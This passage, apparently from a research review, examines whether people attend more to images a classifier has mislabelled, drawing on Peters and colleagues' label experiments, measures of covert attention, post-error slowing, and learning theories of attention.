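| N2pc | Covert | About 200–300 ms after a display or cue | No | Hardly, needs still eyes and many trials |
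| CDA | Covert selection, through what stays in memory | From about 300 ms, while remembering | No | Hardly, for the same reasons |
| Pupil size | Covert with probes; otherwise mainly effort | At each probe, or slowly over the trial | No | Without probes, if lighting is steady |
| Response time | Neither directly | Up to the answer | No | Yes |
| Mouse path | Neither directly | While the hand moves | No | Only with suitably placed options |

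### Following one early glance

If two images appear and one is mislabelled, the observer turns to the mislabelled image within 300 ms, and by 500 ms their attention is evenly split again.

If the observer moved their eyes, the first fixation would show the glance, but dwell time would show it only faintly. If the observer glanced at the mislabelled image for 200 ms during two seconds of viewing and split the other 1,800 ms evenly, that image would receive 1,100 ms and the other 900 ms, or 55% against 45%. Over ten seconds the split would be 51% to 49%, which is easy to mistake for chance. The number of checks would rise by one at most. A typical N2pc study would miss the glance, because researchers discard trials with noticeable eye movements. Kappenman and colleagues removed any trial with a movement larger than a tenth of a degree.

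If the observer kept their eyes still, an eye tracker would detect nothing except perhaps a few more microsaccades towards the mislabelled image. The N2pc, averaged over many such trials, could then reveal the shift of attention. Pupil-probe, dot-probe, letter-report and temporal-order judgement tasks could detect it if their stimuli appeared at 250 ms, but not at one second. The value of w for the mislabelled image would be above 0.5 at 250 ms and 0.5 at 1.7 seconds.

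In a search task, the observer might find a target on the mislabelled image slightly sooner if the target was there from the start. The contralateral delay activity (CDA) would stay near zero if the observer kept both images in memory, because the signals from one item on each side cancel out. Response time and the mouse path would change only if the glance affected or delayed the decision.

A wrong label may not shift attention within 300 ms. A threatening picture can attract attention through its appearance, but an observer has to categorise an image before they can tell that its label is wrong. If this takes 600 ms, the shift will come after the usual N2pc window. Researchers could look for a later shift by varying when the images flicker, such as at 300 ms, 800 ms and 1.7 seconds, and by tracking the eyes throughout.

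### When measures disagree

Kappenman and colleagues found much the same pattern as in this example. The N2pc showed an early shift of attention towards the threatening picture, but people took 529 ms to respond to dots in that picture's place and 527 ms to respond to dots in the neutral picture's place, a difference well within chance. They think attention had probably moved on by the time the dots appeared.

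The two measures also did not correlate across participants (r = −0.08), but this is weak evidence that they reflect different things, because the dot-probe score was so unreliable. When Kappenman and colleagues compared each person's odd-numbered trials with their even-numbered ones, the correlation was 0.52 for the N2pc and only 0.03 for the dot-probe score. The highest correlation to expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is about 0.12 here, even if both reflect exactly the same shifts of attention.

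Low reliability is a general problem with dot-probe scores. *No Evidence of Reliability Across 36 Variations of the Emotional Dot-Probe Task* tested 9,600 people with different pictures, layouts and delays, including a delay of only 100 ms, and none of the 36 versions had a reliability above zero.

Much of the trouble comes from subtracting one response time from another. In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) Augments the Effects of Gamified, Mobile Attention*, average response times on odd and even trials correlated at about 0.96 in the first dot-probe task, but the threat scores calculated from them correlated at only 0.06. Some people are consistently fast and others consistently slow, and subtraction removes this difference between them. Suppose two average times each have a reliability of 0.97 and correlate with each other at 0.96. If they vary equally between people, the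 reliability of their difference is

(0.97 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.96) = 0.25

This matters most for comparing individuals. A dot-probe task could not identify which clinicians are most alert to wrong labels, but it might still show whether wrong labels attract attention on average. According to *Reliability of attention bias and attention bias variability to climate change images*, such tasks may still be suitable for measuring the effects of an experimental intervention.

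Measures agree better when they come from the same task. In *An Eye-Tracking Study of Attention Biases in Children at High Familial Risk*, scores from search times correlated at 0.52 to 0.69 with scores from eye movements during the search. Correlations between different tasks were mostly near zero, and for angry faces, dot-probe scores correlated negatively with both search scores (−0.37 and −0.43).

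Eye movements can also hide an effect of covert attention. Petrova, Wentura and Bermeitinger (2013), in *What Happens during the Stimulus Onset Asynchrony in the Dot-Probe Task?*, found a bias in response times only on trials where participants had not moved their eyes. When they analysed all trials together, the bias was not significant.

A disagreement between two measures is informative only if both are reliable enough for the question. If a mislabelled image produced a clear N2pc but w was 0.5 at a later flicker, the simplest explanation would be that attention shifted to the image and then returned to an even split. If the pupils widened while w stayed at 0.5, the wrong label may have required more effort without drawing attention to either image. An even w at 1.7 seconds and equal dwell times would be evidence against a lasting shift, but the observer could still have attended covertly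 to the mislabelled image in the first half-second.

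## Do people attend more to images labelled wrongly?

People did not attend more to wrongly labelled images in the most direct test so far. Peters and colleagues showed students two images at once, one labelled correctly and one wrongly, and the students divided their attention evenly between them. Their attentional capacity may have been slightly lower when a label was wrong, but the difference was small and uncertain. These results come from a single laboratory, which used simple drawings and labels that the researchers wrote themselves.

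### Drawings that people can learn to sort

Peters and colleagues used artificial drawings like those in *Interacting with fallible AI*, with fixed rules that students could learn in one session. Each drawing, or form, has five points, five straight lines and one curved line, in dark blue or dark red on a grey background. Each form is either Type A or Type B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Blue forms | Concave curve, wider than high | Convex curve, higher than wide |
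| Red forms | Concave curve, higher than wide | Concave curve, wider than high |

Blue forms are easier to sort because people can tell the type from the curve alone. All red forms have a concave curve, so people have to compare width with height, which is harder the closer the two are. The two types of blue form also differ in their proportions, but a wide form is Type A if it is blue and Type B if it is red, so anyone who sorts by proportions has to remember to reverse the rule when the colour changes.

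Participants practised sorting the forms, first with examples and then without, and a sound after each answer indicated whether it was right. Those who scored below 80% got another round of practice.

### Harder forms received less attention

People may be less certain about an image that is hard to categorise, and that uncertainty alone could attract attention. Experiment 1 tested this idea with 32 students, who saw no labels. On each trial, two forms appeared and flickered 700 ms later, and participants reported which had flickered first. After a quarter of the trials, they also had two seconds to say which type the forms were. The three participants who performed best across both tasks received a bonus of 20 euros.

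There were three kinds of pair. In the first, the probe was red and the reference was blue. In the second, both forms were red, but the probe's width and height were harder to tell apart. In the third, both forms were blue, and Peters and colleagues expected no difference. Each kind of pair appeared 20 times at each of the seven SOAs.

Peters and colleagues predicted that the harder form would receive more attention. Instead, w for a red form beside a blue one was 0.45 (95% HDI [0.44, 0.47]), so the easier blue form received about 55% of the attention. For two red forms and for two blue forms, w was 0.51 [0.49, 0.53], close to an even split. Capacity was between 93 and 96 Hz for all three kinds of pair.

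Time pressure may explain why the easier form had the advantage. Participants had two seconds to categorise two forms and could win a bonus, so they had good reason to start with the one they could solve. Peters and colleagues accept that the effect could disappear or reverse without the time limit. If so, the result is specific to this task and does not establish that hard images generally receive less attention.

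A simpler explanation is colour. Dark blue contrasts more strongly with the grey background than dark red does. Based on the published colour codes, the blue is about 63 points from the background on a standard lightness scale from 0 to 100, and the red about 50. Krüger and colleagues had already found that contrast in brightness can raise w even for items with no special meaning. Peters and colleagues think it unlikely that colour produced the whole effect. They argue that the two contrasts are similar in size, that the lines were thin compared with the thick bars or filled circles typical of such studies, and that participants were busy with the more abstract task of categorising.

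However, accuracy in the same experiment makes difficulty a less convincing explanation. Participants categorised 69% of blue forms and 63% of red forms correctly, a gap of about 7 percentage points. The gap within the red forms was larger, with 68% correct at the easier proportions and 57% at the harder ones. If difficulty determined where attention went, pairs of two red forms should have produced at least as strong an effect, but they produced none.

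Difficulty may still have mattered indirectly. Participants may have learned that blue forms were easy and used colour to choose which form to deal with first. Colour is visible at a glance, but people have to examine a red form to tell that its width and height are nearly equal. Swapping the colours, as Peters and colleagues suggest, would help settle this. If participants then favoured red forms because these were now the easy ones, the preference would come from learning, but if they still favoured blue, its appearance would be the likelier cause.

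Peters and colleagues also looked for an effect of difficulty in an unplanned analysis of the data from Experiment 2. The probe's w was 0.48 when the probe was the harder form, 0.51 when the two forms were equally hard and 0.52 when the probe was the easier form. The effect was in the same direction as in Experiment 1 but smaller. This analysis combined red-and-blue pairs with pairs of two red forms, so it does not remove the problem of colour.

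### Two images under one label

Experiment 2 added the labels. Peters and colleagues preregistered it, recording their plans publicly beforehand. They recruited 51 students, about a third of whom had also taken part in Experiment 1, and excluded two whose temporal-order judgements were at chance level at every SOA. This time, only people who reached 80% correct during practice could go on to the main part. The participants could therefore recognise wrong labels, but the results may not hold for people who are worse at the task.

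A letter in the middle of the screen, A or B, labelled both forms. It changed every 30 trials, so participants didn't have to read it on every trial. When the letter was A, two Type A forms were both labelled correctly, and two Type B forms were both labelled wrongly. If there was one form of each type, the Type B form was labelled wrongly and served as the probe. Each of these three combinations occurred 280 times.

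The letter changed between blocks, so a Type A form had a correct label in some blocks and a wrong one in others. A difference in how the two types look therefore cannot by itself produce a difference between correctly and wrongly labelled forms.

Each trial began with the letter and the two forms. The only delay before the flicker given in the article is the 1.7 to 1.9 seconds of the practice trials. Participants reported which form had flickered first. The computer then highlighted each form in turn, and participants had three seconds to judge whether its label was correct.

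On a quarter of the trials, participants could also ask to see a form again later. Peters and colleagues wanted to know whether people judge labels better if they can postpone a decision. Only 12 participants chose this option, about 10 times each on average out of 420 opportunities, which was too little data for the planned comparison. In his dissertation, Peters suspects that participants ignored the option because the experiment was already so long and complicated. He thinks a separate experiment would have been better.

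### An even split between right and wrong

When one label was correct and the other was wrong, w for the wrongly labelled form was 0.50 [0.49, 0.51]. Peters and colleagues had predicted a value above 0.5.

This result is unlikely to be due to too little data. Before the experiment, Peters and colleagues simulated it to find out how many participants they needed. Assuming a w of around 0.60 for one of the conditions, they estimated that 43 participants would give them an 83% chance of detecting all the effects they expected, and they had 49. The interval around 0.50 is narrow enough to make even a w of 0.52 improbable, at least as an average over participants and trials.

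Some participants had a w slightly above 0.5 and others slightly below it, but Peters and colleagues attribute most of these deviations to measurement uncertainty. At the end of the experiment, they asked participants whether they had focused more on forms whose labels they were sure were correct or on forms whose labels they were unsure about. Those who reported focusing on the uncertain ones had an average w of 0.51, barely above the 0.50 of the others.

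Participants may also have missed many of the wrong labels, which would make any effect look smaller. The article does not report how accurately they judged the labels overall. In Experiment 1, participants categorised 66% of the forms correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A person who scores 66% on such a task might know the answer about 32% of the time and guess otherwise. If a wrong label attracted attention only when the person recognised it as wrong, a w of 0.51 over all trials would mean a w of roughly 0.53 on the trials where they recognised it. At 80% correct, the figure would be about 0.52. So even if participants missed many errors, the ones they noticed probably did not attract much attention when the forms flickered.

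### A small and uncertain drop in capacity

Capacity was 112 Hz [106, 118] when both labels were correct, 106 Hz [100, 111] when both were wrong and 107 Hz [101, 112] when one was wrong. The difference between two correct and two wrong labels was 6 Hz [−2.1, 14]. This interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no drop.

Peters and colleagues treated a drop of up to 5 Hz as too small to matter. The drop was 1.49 times as likely to be above 5 Hz as below it, a probability of about 60%. They call this anecdotal evidence, a conventional term for evidence that barely favours one side. If the range of plausible differences is roughly bell-shaped, the probability of any drop is about 93%. Wrong labels therefore probably reduced capacity a little, but the reduction is only slightly more likely than not to have been large enough to matter.

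Peters and colleagues write in their abstract that misclassifications reduce attentional capacity, without mentioning this uncertainty. In the results section they report a tendency and weak support, and this more cautious wording fits the data better. *Interpreting Changes in Visual Attention*, a conference talk abstract by Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau, repeats the stronger claim in much the same way.

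According to the race formula from TVA, a drop in capacity from 112 to 106 Hz has little effect on how often people judge the order of the flickers correctly. When attention is split evenly, the chance of a correct judgment is 1 − 0.5 × exp(−C × s / 2), where C is the capacity in Hz and s is the time between the flickers in seconds. The table also includes 60 and 50 Hz, the capacities Peters and colleagues assumed when planning their sample size.

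| Capacity | Correct at 16.7 ms | Correct at 50 ms | Correct at 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 Hz (two correct labels) | 80.3% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| 106 Hz (two wrong labels) | 79.3% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| 60 Hz (assumed in planning) | 69.7% | 88.8% | 97.5% |
| 50 Hz (assumed in planning) | 67.0% | 85.7% | 95.9% |

A drop from 112 to 106 Hz lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point at 16.7 ms and half a point at 50 ms. One form flickered before the other on 232 of each participant's 280 trials with two correct labels. On those 232 trials, a typical participant would make about 21.4 mistakes at 112 Hz and 22.8 at 106 Hz, a difference of between one and two mistakes. A drop from 60 to 50 Hz would have added about six.

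The task was too easy to measure capacity precisely. Peters and colleagues suggest that the values were high because many participants knew the task, the forms were large, and the screen showed nothing else to distract them. They recommend harder temporal-order judgements in future studies.

When mistakes are this rare, accidental key presses could also distort the estimates. At 112 Hz, the formula predicts about 0.1 mistakes in the 56 trials with flickers 100 ms apart. A participant who sees the order correctly but presses the wrong key once has made ten times as many. The basic formula has no term for such slips, so they count as slow processing. If participants slipped slightly more often while preparing to reject a label, their estimated capacity would drop even though they saw the flickers just as well. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the effect is only one or two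 mistakes per person, which slips could explain.

It is also unclear whether wrong labels lowered capacity or correct labels raised it. Every trial in Experiment 2 had a letter meant as a label, so there was no neutral condition for comparison. Experiment 1 had no labels and produced capacities of 93 to 96 Hz, but its timing and most of its participants were different. A neutral symbol in place of the letter on some trials would have given a proper baseline.

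### Did the drop help people judge the labels?

Peters and colleagues consider whether participants quickly noticed wrong labels and prepared for the harder task of rejecting them. Capacity was about as low with one wrong label as with two, which fits the idea that any error is enough to lower it. Alternatively, noticing an error may briefly disrupt attention, as people's own mistakes can.

Peters and colleagues found almost no correlation between the size of participants' drop in capacity and how accurately they judged the labels (r = 0.04). The data were five to six times as probable if the two were unrelated as if they were related. If the drop reflected useful preparation, participants with a larger drop might have judged the labels more accurately.

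The lack of a correlation is only weak evidence against a connection, however, because a drop of one or two mistakes is almost impossible to measure in individuals. Like the dot-probe scores, the drop is the difference between two noisy estimates, so it is too noisy to correlate strongly with any other measure.

Differences between people were larger than the effect of the labels. Participants who reported focusing on forms they were sure about had a capacity about 22 Hz [2.1, 41] lower than those who reported no preference. Peters and colleagues found this after the fact and can only speculate about the reason. People who found the flicker task hard may have had no attention to spare for uncertain forms, or more motivated participants may have done better at the flicker task and also taken on the uncertain forms.

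### Why might a wrong label not attract attention?

Across the three combinations, only 840 of the 1,680 labels were correct, the rate expected from guessing between two types. Participants therefore had no reason to rely on the labels or to be surprised by a wrong one. They also had to judge both labels on every trial, so they needed to check both forms however they were labelled. The clinician with the mammogram, by contrast, uses a system that is usually right, so they have reason to rely on it and an apparent error stands out. The labels' low accuracy seems the most serious limitation of the experiment. Labels that were right 90% of the time would make a fairer test, though collecting enough errors would take many more trials.

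Participants also knew that no AI had produced the labels. Peters and colleagues asked them to imagine that one had, and called the labels "AI advice" throughout. They did this because many students in their pool had already taken part in studies that presented invented advice as real, and were unlikely to believe it again. They argue that a wrong label should affect attention similarly whether or not people believe it comes from an AI. This is plausible if the effect comes from the mismatch between a form and a letter, which is equally visible either way, but less plausible if it comes from distrust, since there was no actual system to distrust. Peters and colleagues recommend that studies with new participants present the labels as the work of a real AI.

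Participants may also have treated the two tasks separately. They could judge the flicker without knowing the type of either form, and they had three seconds per form afterwards to think about the labels. Anyone who categorised the forms only then would not have known which label was wrong when the forms flickered. Peters raises this concern and suggests reversing the order of the tasks or tracking participants' gaze.

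He also takes the effects on C and w as a sign that the manipulation worked. But the effect on C is uncertain, and the effect of difficulty on w may be due to colour, so neither is strong evidence that participants had categorised the forms before the flicker.

Finally, the method may be poorly suited to this kind of error, as Peters suspects. Banh and colleagues changed w with spoken instructions alone, but those instructions named a single colour, which people can pick out at a glance. Working out that a label doesn't match its image takes several steps.

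### Could the letter attract attention to the correct image?

Only the correctly labelled image matched the letter in the middle of the screen. If people tend to attend to things that match what they have in mind, the letter may have pulled attention towards that image while the error pulled it towards the wrongly labelled one. The two effects could have cancelled out, leaving w at 0.5. This is an inference from other research, and Peters and colleagues did not test it.

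Evidence for such a pull comes mainly from visual search. *Working-Memory-Guided Attention Competes with Exogenous Attention but Not with Endogenous Attention* describes an experiment by Soto and Humphreys in which people memorised a coloured shape and then looked for a tilted line among three vertical ones. Each line was inside a coloured shape. People took longer when a shape around one of the vertical lines matched the memorised shape, which suggests that it drew their attention away from the target. According to *Attentional Guidance from Multiple Working Memory Representations*, this happens even when people know the matching item is never the target.

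According to recent work described in *Coarse matching was sufficient to capture attention by working memory representations*, a rough mental template may be enough to guide attention early on, although people need a more precise one to decide whether they have found the target.

In *The Guidance of Verbal Working Memory Content to Attention*, Duan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether remembering a colour word draws attention to that colour. Participants memorised the word "red" or "yellow" and then searched for an arrow pointing up or down among arrows pointing left or right, one of which was sometimes red or yellow. The 33 participants in the analysis were slower when a coloured arrow was present, but whether its colour matched the memorised word made no significant difference. When 29 other people saw the word but did not have to remember it, the coloured arrow had no significant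 effect.

Duan and colleagues conclude that words in memory guide attention towards items with the same or similar meaning. But both colours slowed people about equally, so a simpler explanation may be that remembering any word made it harder to ignore any coloured arrow. The effect was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). Duan and colleagues also claim that this effect weakened when the search began 950 ms after the word instead of 250 ms. People were faster overall after the longer delay, but the slowing caused by coloured arrows did not differ significantly between delays.

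They also describe an experiment by Calleja and Rich that counts against the idea. People memorised a picture of an object or the name of its category. Objects that looked like the one in memory captured attention, but other members of the same category did not. Type A forms also vary in appearance, with both blue and red forms of different proportions, so the letter A might do little to attract attention to them.

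The even split of attention that Banh and colleagues found after "not green" is closer to the situation with labels. They suggest that the green bar may have received some attention because the instruction named it, even though the red bar was the target. If so, attention can split evenly when one item is named and the other is the target. But they are cautious about this explanation because participants may sometimes have failed to process the whole instruction before the bars flickered.

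The long delay before the flicker makes cancellation less likely in the experiment with labels. In *The Rejection Template of Working Memory Operates after Attention Capture*, items that matched people's memory captured attention at first, and people then suppressed it. If the letter's pull was similarly brief, it could have ended well before 1.7 seconds. Any brief pull from the error could also have ended by then, in which case w would be 0.5 without any cancellation.

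A control group could separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the error. Its members would see the same letters and forms and give the same answers, but their instructions would describe the letter as a category to compare the forms with and would not mention AI. If they attended more to the matching form, while people who believed the letter was an AI's label split their attention evenly, the error would have had an effect of its own. If both groups split their attention evenly, there would be little reason to think the letter had hidden an effect of the error.

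## What does seeing an error do to attention in the next moments?

After making a mistake, people usually respond more slowly the next time, and they may also see less well for a second or so. Their brains also respond to mistakes that other people or algorithms make. These effects may help explain why participants seemed to have slightly less attentional capacity when a label was wrong. However, the evidence comes from other settings, mostly simple tasks in which people press the wrong key. In the closest study, people watched an algorithm judge the direction of arrows.

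### Caution or surprise?

Psychologists use the term post-error slowing for the longer response time after a person makes a mistake. The traditional explanation is that people become more cautious and wait for more evidence before responding again, so their next response should be slower but more accurate. The main rival explanation is that errors are surprising because they are usually rare, so they draw attention away from the task. The next response is then slow because attention has to return, and there is no reason to expect it to be more accurate.

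In *Post-error slowing*, Notebaert, Houtman and colleagues (2009) tested the two explanations by varying how often people made errors. Sixteen students pressed one of four buttons to indicate the colour of a square, and a letter on the screen then showed whether they were right. The computer adjusted the brightness of the squares to keep accuracy near 75%, 55% or 35%. At 75%, students responded 25 ms more slowly after an error than after a correct answer. At 35%, they responded 50 ms more slowly after a correct answer than after an error. At 55%, the difference was 5 ms, well within chance.

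Surprise, unlike caution, explains why people would slow down after getting something right, because correct answers were rarer than errors in the hardest condition.

In a second experiment, a tone unrelated to the answer replaced the letter. Sixteen students responded 9 ms more slowly after a tone that occurred on 25% of trials than after one that occurred on 75%. Errors that were about as rare had slowed people by 25 ms, so rarity may explain only part of that slowing. Notebaert and colleagues suggest that the tones mattered less to the students, or that people need extra time to process unexpected feedback about their own performance.

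Other studies also found no slowing when errors were common. *The Pe as an index of internal orienting to errors* describes an experiment in which slowing was greatest with 10% errors, smaller with 30% and absent with 50%. In *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, errors or error feedback made up 50% to 76% of trials, and people did not slow down after either. When 76% of their movements were wrong, they started a movement about 11 ms sooner if the previous one was wrong.

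Smaller changes in the error rate may not matter. In an experiment with 16 people, also reported in *The Pe as an index of internal orienting to errors*, a harder task raised the error rate from 20% to 29% but left the slowing unchanged. In the harder task, though, people who made more errors slowed down less (r = −0.55), as the surprise account predicts. But careful people may both make fewer errors and slow down more after them, so this correlation also fits the caution account.

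Some evidence also suggests that people adjust usefully after errors. In *Rapid adaptive adjustments of selective attention following errors*, participants judged the movement of dots in one colour while ignoring dots in another. After an error, they responded more slowly, but conflicting movement in the ignored dots caused fewer extra mistakes than usual.

The time between trials may explain part of the disagreement. According to *Different temporal dynamics after conflicts and errors in children and adults*, studies tend to find better accuracy after an error when the gaps are long and worse accuracy when they are short. People may therefore be surprised first and become cautious later. Murphy, van Moort and Nieuwenhuis (2016), in *The Pupillary Orienting Response Predicts Adaptive Behavioral Adjustment after Errors*, used long gaps and measured how much people's pupils widened after an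 error, a common sign of surprise. The more the pupils widened, the more people slowed down and the more likely their next answer was to be correct.

Extra time after an error does not always help. In *People are more error-prone after committing an error*, a longer gap between trials reduced the harm done by an error, but allowing people up to two seconds to respond did not improve their accuracy. This suggests that brief distraction is not the only problem, since two seconds should have been enough to recover from it.

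### Seeing less after a mistake

*Blinded by an Error* (Houtman and Notebaert, 2013) measured more directly whether people see less after an error, which slower responses do not show. Twenty students saw three arrows and pressed a key for the direction of the middle one. They often got it wrong because the middle arrow was visible for only 30 ms and the outer ones sometimes pointed the other way. Feedback appeared immediately, and a tenth of a second later a rapid stream of 14 characters began. The stream usually contained 13 digits and one letter, and the students had to report the letter.

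The 18 students in the analysis missed the letter on 21.8% of trials after an error and 10.3% after a correct response. The letter's position in the stream (first, third or sixth) did not significantly affect how often they missed it. A general lapse of concentration is unlikely to explain the effect, because students did not miss more letters on the trial before an error. Detection was also poorer after errors in a second experiment without immediate feedback, so the feedback alone cannot have caused the effect.

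However, students were wrong on 46% of trials when the arrows conflicted and 12% when they agreed. Most errors therefore followed conflicting arrows, and the effort of handling that conflict may have contributed to the missed letters. Students may also have become more reluctant to report a letter they had only partly seen, since they missed more letters after errors but did not report more wrong letters.

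*Interference Control Modulations Over Conscious Perception* separates reluctance to report seeing something from poorer perception of it. Participants did a Stroop task, in which the meaning of a word can conflict with the colour it is printed in, and also looked for a faint striped patch. When the patch came after the Stroop task, an error made people less able to tell whether the patch was there and more reluctant to say they had seen it. When the two tasks overlapped, an error did not significantly change how well they could detect the patch.

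Houtman and Notebaert's third experiment counts against surprise, the explanation Notebaert had proposed. Irrelevant red signals made people worse at detecting the letter whether the signals were rare or common. The researchers interpret this as support for a bottleneck, meaning that checking for errors uses limited mental resources that people also need for the next task, so even an expected error would make them worse at that task.

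How long the disruption lasts is less clear. In *Errors Disrupt Subsequent Early Attentional Processes* (Van der Borght, Schevernels and colleagues, 2016), 30 people responded to letters and then identified a shape as a triangle or a diamond. The shape appeared half a second after the letter response for one group and one second after it for the other. When people had made an error on the letters, the shape produced a smaller N1, an early attention-related brain response at the back of the head. The reduction did not differ significantly between the two delays. People also identified whichever shape was rarer less accurately after an error (66% correct) than after a correct response (75%).

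People's response times suggest some recovery. An error slowed them by 22 ms at the shorter delay and 8 ms at the longer one, although the difference between these two slowdowns could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The experiment found evidence of disruption one second after an error but did not test longer delays.

### Errors made by someone or something else

People who check a classifier's labels observe errors rather than make them. The brain responds to both kinds of error, but later to observed ones. In one experiment, 16 people did an arrow task, then watched an experimenter do it and counted the experimenter's mistakes. After their own errors, the voltage near the top of the head became more negative and differed most from that after correct responses at 80 ms. After the experimenter's errors, a similar change peaked at about 250 ms.

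de Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, adapted this experiment to algorithms. Participants saw an arrow, and then one of two circles lit up to show which direction the algorithm had chosen. Every so often, they had to say whether the last choice was correct. Two of the four algorithms were right 90% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. The participants read that expert programmers had written one algorithm of each kind and weak programmers the others.

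The 19 people in the analysis showed two responses to the algorithms' errors. The voltage became more negative at around 220 ms, and this change did not depend significantly on how often the algorithm was right. At around 320 ms, the voltage became more positive, and this change was larger when the algorithm was more reliable. Errors by the 90% algorithms produced a voltage 6.1 microvolts higher than their correct choices did, compared with a difference of 2.4 microvolts for the 60% algorithms. The later response is probably related to becoming aware of an error and turning attention to it, so this result fits the surprise account. But the smaller difference was still statistically significant, which suggests that people continue to register a machine's errors when they are common.

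The stories about the programmers had no detectable effect on either brain response. They influenced trust ratings at first, but after participants had watched each algorithm once, the ratings mainly followed how often it was right.

The original data clearly show that the later brain response was larger when people reported more trust in the algorithm, although *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, a review, describes the opposite relationship. The data do not show that trust caused the larger response. People trusted the reliable algorithms more, and those algorithms made fewer errors, so the rarity of errors could explain the relationship.

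The brain's response to an error does not show how well people perform afterwards. According to *Slowing after Observed Error Transfers across Tasks*, people slow down after observing an error even if they then do a different task. At all three error rates in the study, they were about as accurate as after observing a correct response. One explanation the paper offers is that other people's mistakes matter less to people than their own. If so, seeing a wrong label probably has a smaller effect than research on people's own errors suggests.

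### What could explain the drop in capacity?

If the small drop that Peters and colleagues found is real, surprise is an unlikely cause. Half the labels were wrong, and Notebaert and colleagues found no clear slowing when errors were nearly this common. Both labels were correct on only one-third of trials, which is close to the condition in which Notebaert's students slowed down after correct answers. Surprise should therefore have lowered capacity when both labels were correct, but capacity was highest on those trials.

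Participants may have at first expected an AI to be right most of the time and been surprised by the early errors. That surprise probably would not have lasted through the 840 trials with labels, since de Visser's participants adjusted their ratings after watching each algorithm for about 160 trials.

Caution does not explain the drop either. Participants who were more careful should have judged the order of the flickers more accurately, which would have raised capacity. The drop is also unlikely to be a leftover from the previous trial, because right and wrong labels came in random order.

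A bottleneck could lower capacity even when errors are common. The delay of at least 1.7 seconds before the flicker is evidence against this account, but weaker evidence than it seems, because the disruption starts only when the participant notices the error. If noticing took 700 ms, as little as one second remained before the flicker, and Van der Borght and colleagues still found a weaker visual response one second after an error. If participants noticed the error within 300 ms, most of the disruption had probably passed by the time the flicker began.

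The effort of preparing to answer "wrong" fits the timing better, because it could last until participants answered. This explanation also doesn't require errors to be rare, and the effort resembles the added difficulty that Banh and colleagues found in understanding "not". Preparing two "wrong" answers should perhaps take more effort than preparing one, yet capacity was about the same with one wrong label as with two. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small difference. Remembering which of two forms is wrong may also take effort.

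Effort therefore seems the most plausible of these explanations, but the existing data cannot confirm it. Changing the experiment could help, because the explanations predict different results.

| Change to the experiment | Surprise | Bottleneck | Effort of answering "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 10% of labels are wrong | Larger drop for wrong labels | Similar drop | Similar drop |
| 90% of labels are wrong | Drop for correct labels instead | Similar drop for wrong labels | Similar drop for wrong labels |
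| The flicker comes later | Drop fades | Drop fades | Drop lasts until the answer |
| Participants do not have to judge the labels | Drop remains | Drop remains | Drop disappears |

Varying the error rate is the most direct test of surprise, but if only 10% of pairs were mislabelled, participants would need 2,800 trials to see 280 errors. A larger drop in capacity would also be hard to interpret, because people who rarely have to answer "wrong" may find that answer harder to give. Adding a rare event unrelated to the labels, like the tones Notebaert and colleagues used, would show how much rarity alone lowers capacity.

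Presenting the flicker later would not settle the question by itself, because the effort may lie in working out the answer rather than in holding it in mind, and that effort would fade too. If participants no longer had to make the judgement, they might stop comparing the labels with the forms. To check whether participants still noticed the errors, researchers could record the brain responses that de Visser and colleagues measured.

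Changing only the question would be simpler. Half the participants could answer "Is the label correct?" and the other half "Is the label wrong?", with the same forms, labels and timing. The second group would answer "no" when the label is correct. If the drop appeared for correct labels in this group, it would come from having to answer "no". If it still appeared for wrong labels, it would more likely come from the mismatch between label and form.

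## Does attention move to the kinds of image a classifier gets wrong?

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether people attend more to a kind of image after learning that a classifier often mislabels it. Peters and colleagues found that attention split evenly between correctly and wrongly labelled forms, but the errors fell on every kind of form, so participants had no pattern to learn. The best evidence is indirect and comes from research on learning, in which people work out, for example, which foods make a fictitious patient ill. Psychologists have proposed two rules for how experience changes attention, and these lead to different predictions for images that a classifier labels unpredictably.

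### Predictive or uncertain?

*Uncertainty and Predictiveness Modulate Attention in Human Predictive Learning* (Chao, McGregor and Sanderson, 2020) illustrates the two rules with the example of a radiologist. An experienced radiologist saves effort by attending to features that reliably indicate disease and ignoring irrelevant ones. But to avoid a misdiagnosis, they also have to attend to features whose meaning is uncertain.

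In 1975, Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that attention to a feature grows when it predicts an outcome better than the other features present. In 1980, John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed that attention to a feature grows when the outcomes that follow it have recently been surprising. Both theories came from research on animals.

To apply them to a classifier, suppose the outcome of interest is that a label turns out to be wrong. The outcome λ is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each feature of the image has an associative strength, V, which is how strongly it leads the person to expect a wrong label. In Mackintosh's theory, V changes after each image:

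change in V = α × θ × (λ − V)

Here α is the attention the feature receives and θ is a constant that reflects how striking the outcome is. People therefore learn faster about features they attend to. Attention to a feature rises if its prediction error, |λ − V|, is smaller than that of the other features in the image, and falls otherwise. Suppose a clinician's V is 0.8 for dense tissue and 0.3 for the image showing the left breast. When a label is wrong, the prediction errors are 0.2 and 0.7, so attention to density rises and attention to the side falls.

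In Pearce and Hall's theory, attention depends on how surprising the outcome was the last time the features appeared:

α next time = |λ − sum of V for all features present|

If dense tissue is the only feature with any associative strength, a wrong label produces a surprise of 0.2 and a correct label a surprise of 0.8. The clinician would attend more to the next dense breast after a correct label than after a wrong one, because they did not expect the label to be correct.

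### Surprise is highest for erratic labels

Suppose the labels for a class of images are right with probability p, and the clinician has learned this. A right label then leaves a surprise of 1 − p, and a wrong label leaves a surprise of p. Averaging over both gives

mean surprise = p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

For a class in which 60% of the labels are right, this is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The table compares it with how predictive the class is, meaning how often someone who knows the class could correctly guess whether a label is right.

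| Labels that are right | Mean surprise | Correct guesses about the label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 95% | 0.095 | 95% |
| 60% | 0.48 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5% | 0.095 | 95% |
| 0% | 0 | 100% |

If surprise guides attention, people should attend most to classes that the classifier labels erratically. A class that the classifier always mislabels should eventually receive no extra attention, even though it contains the most errors.

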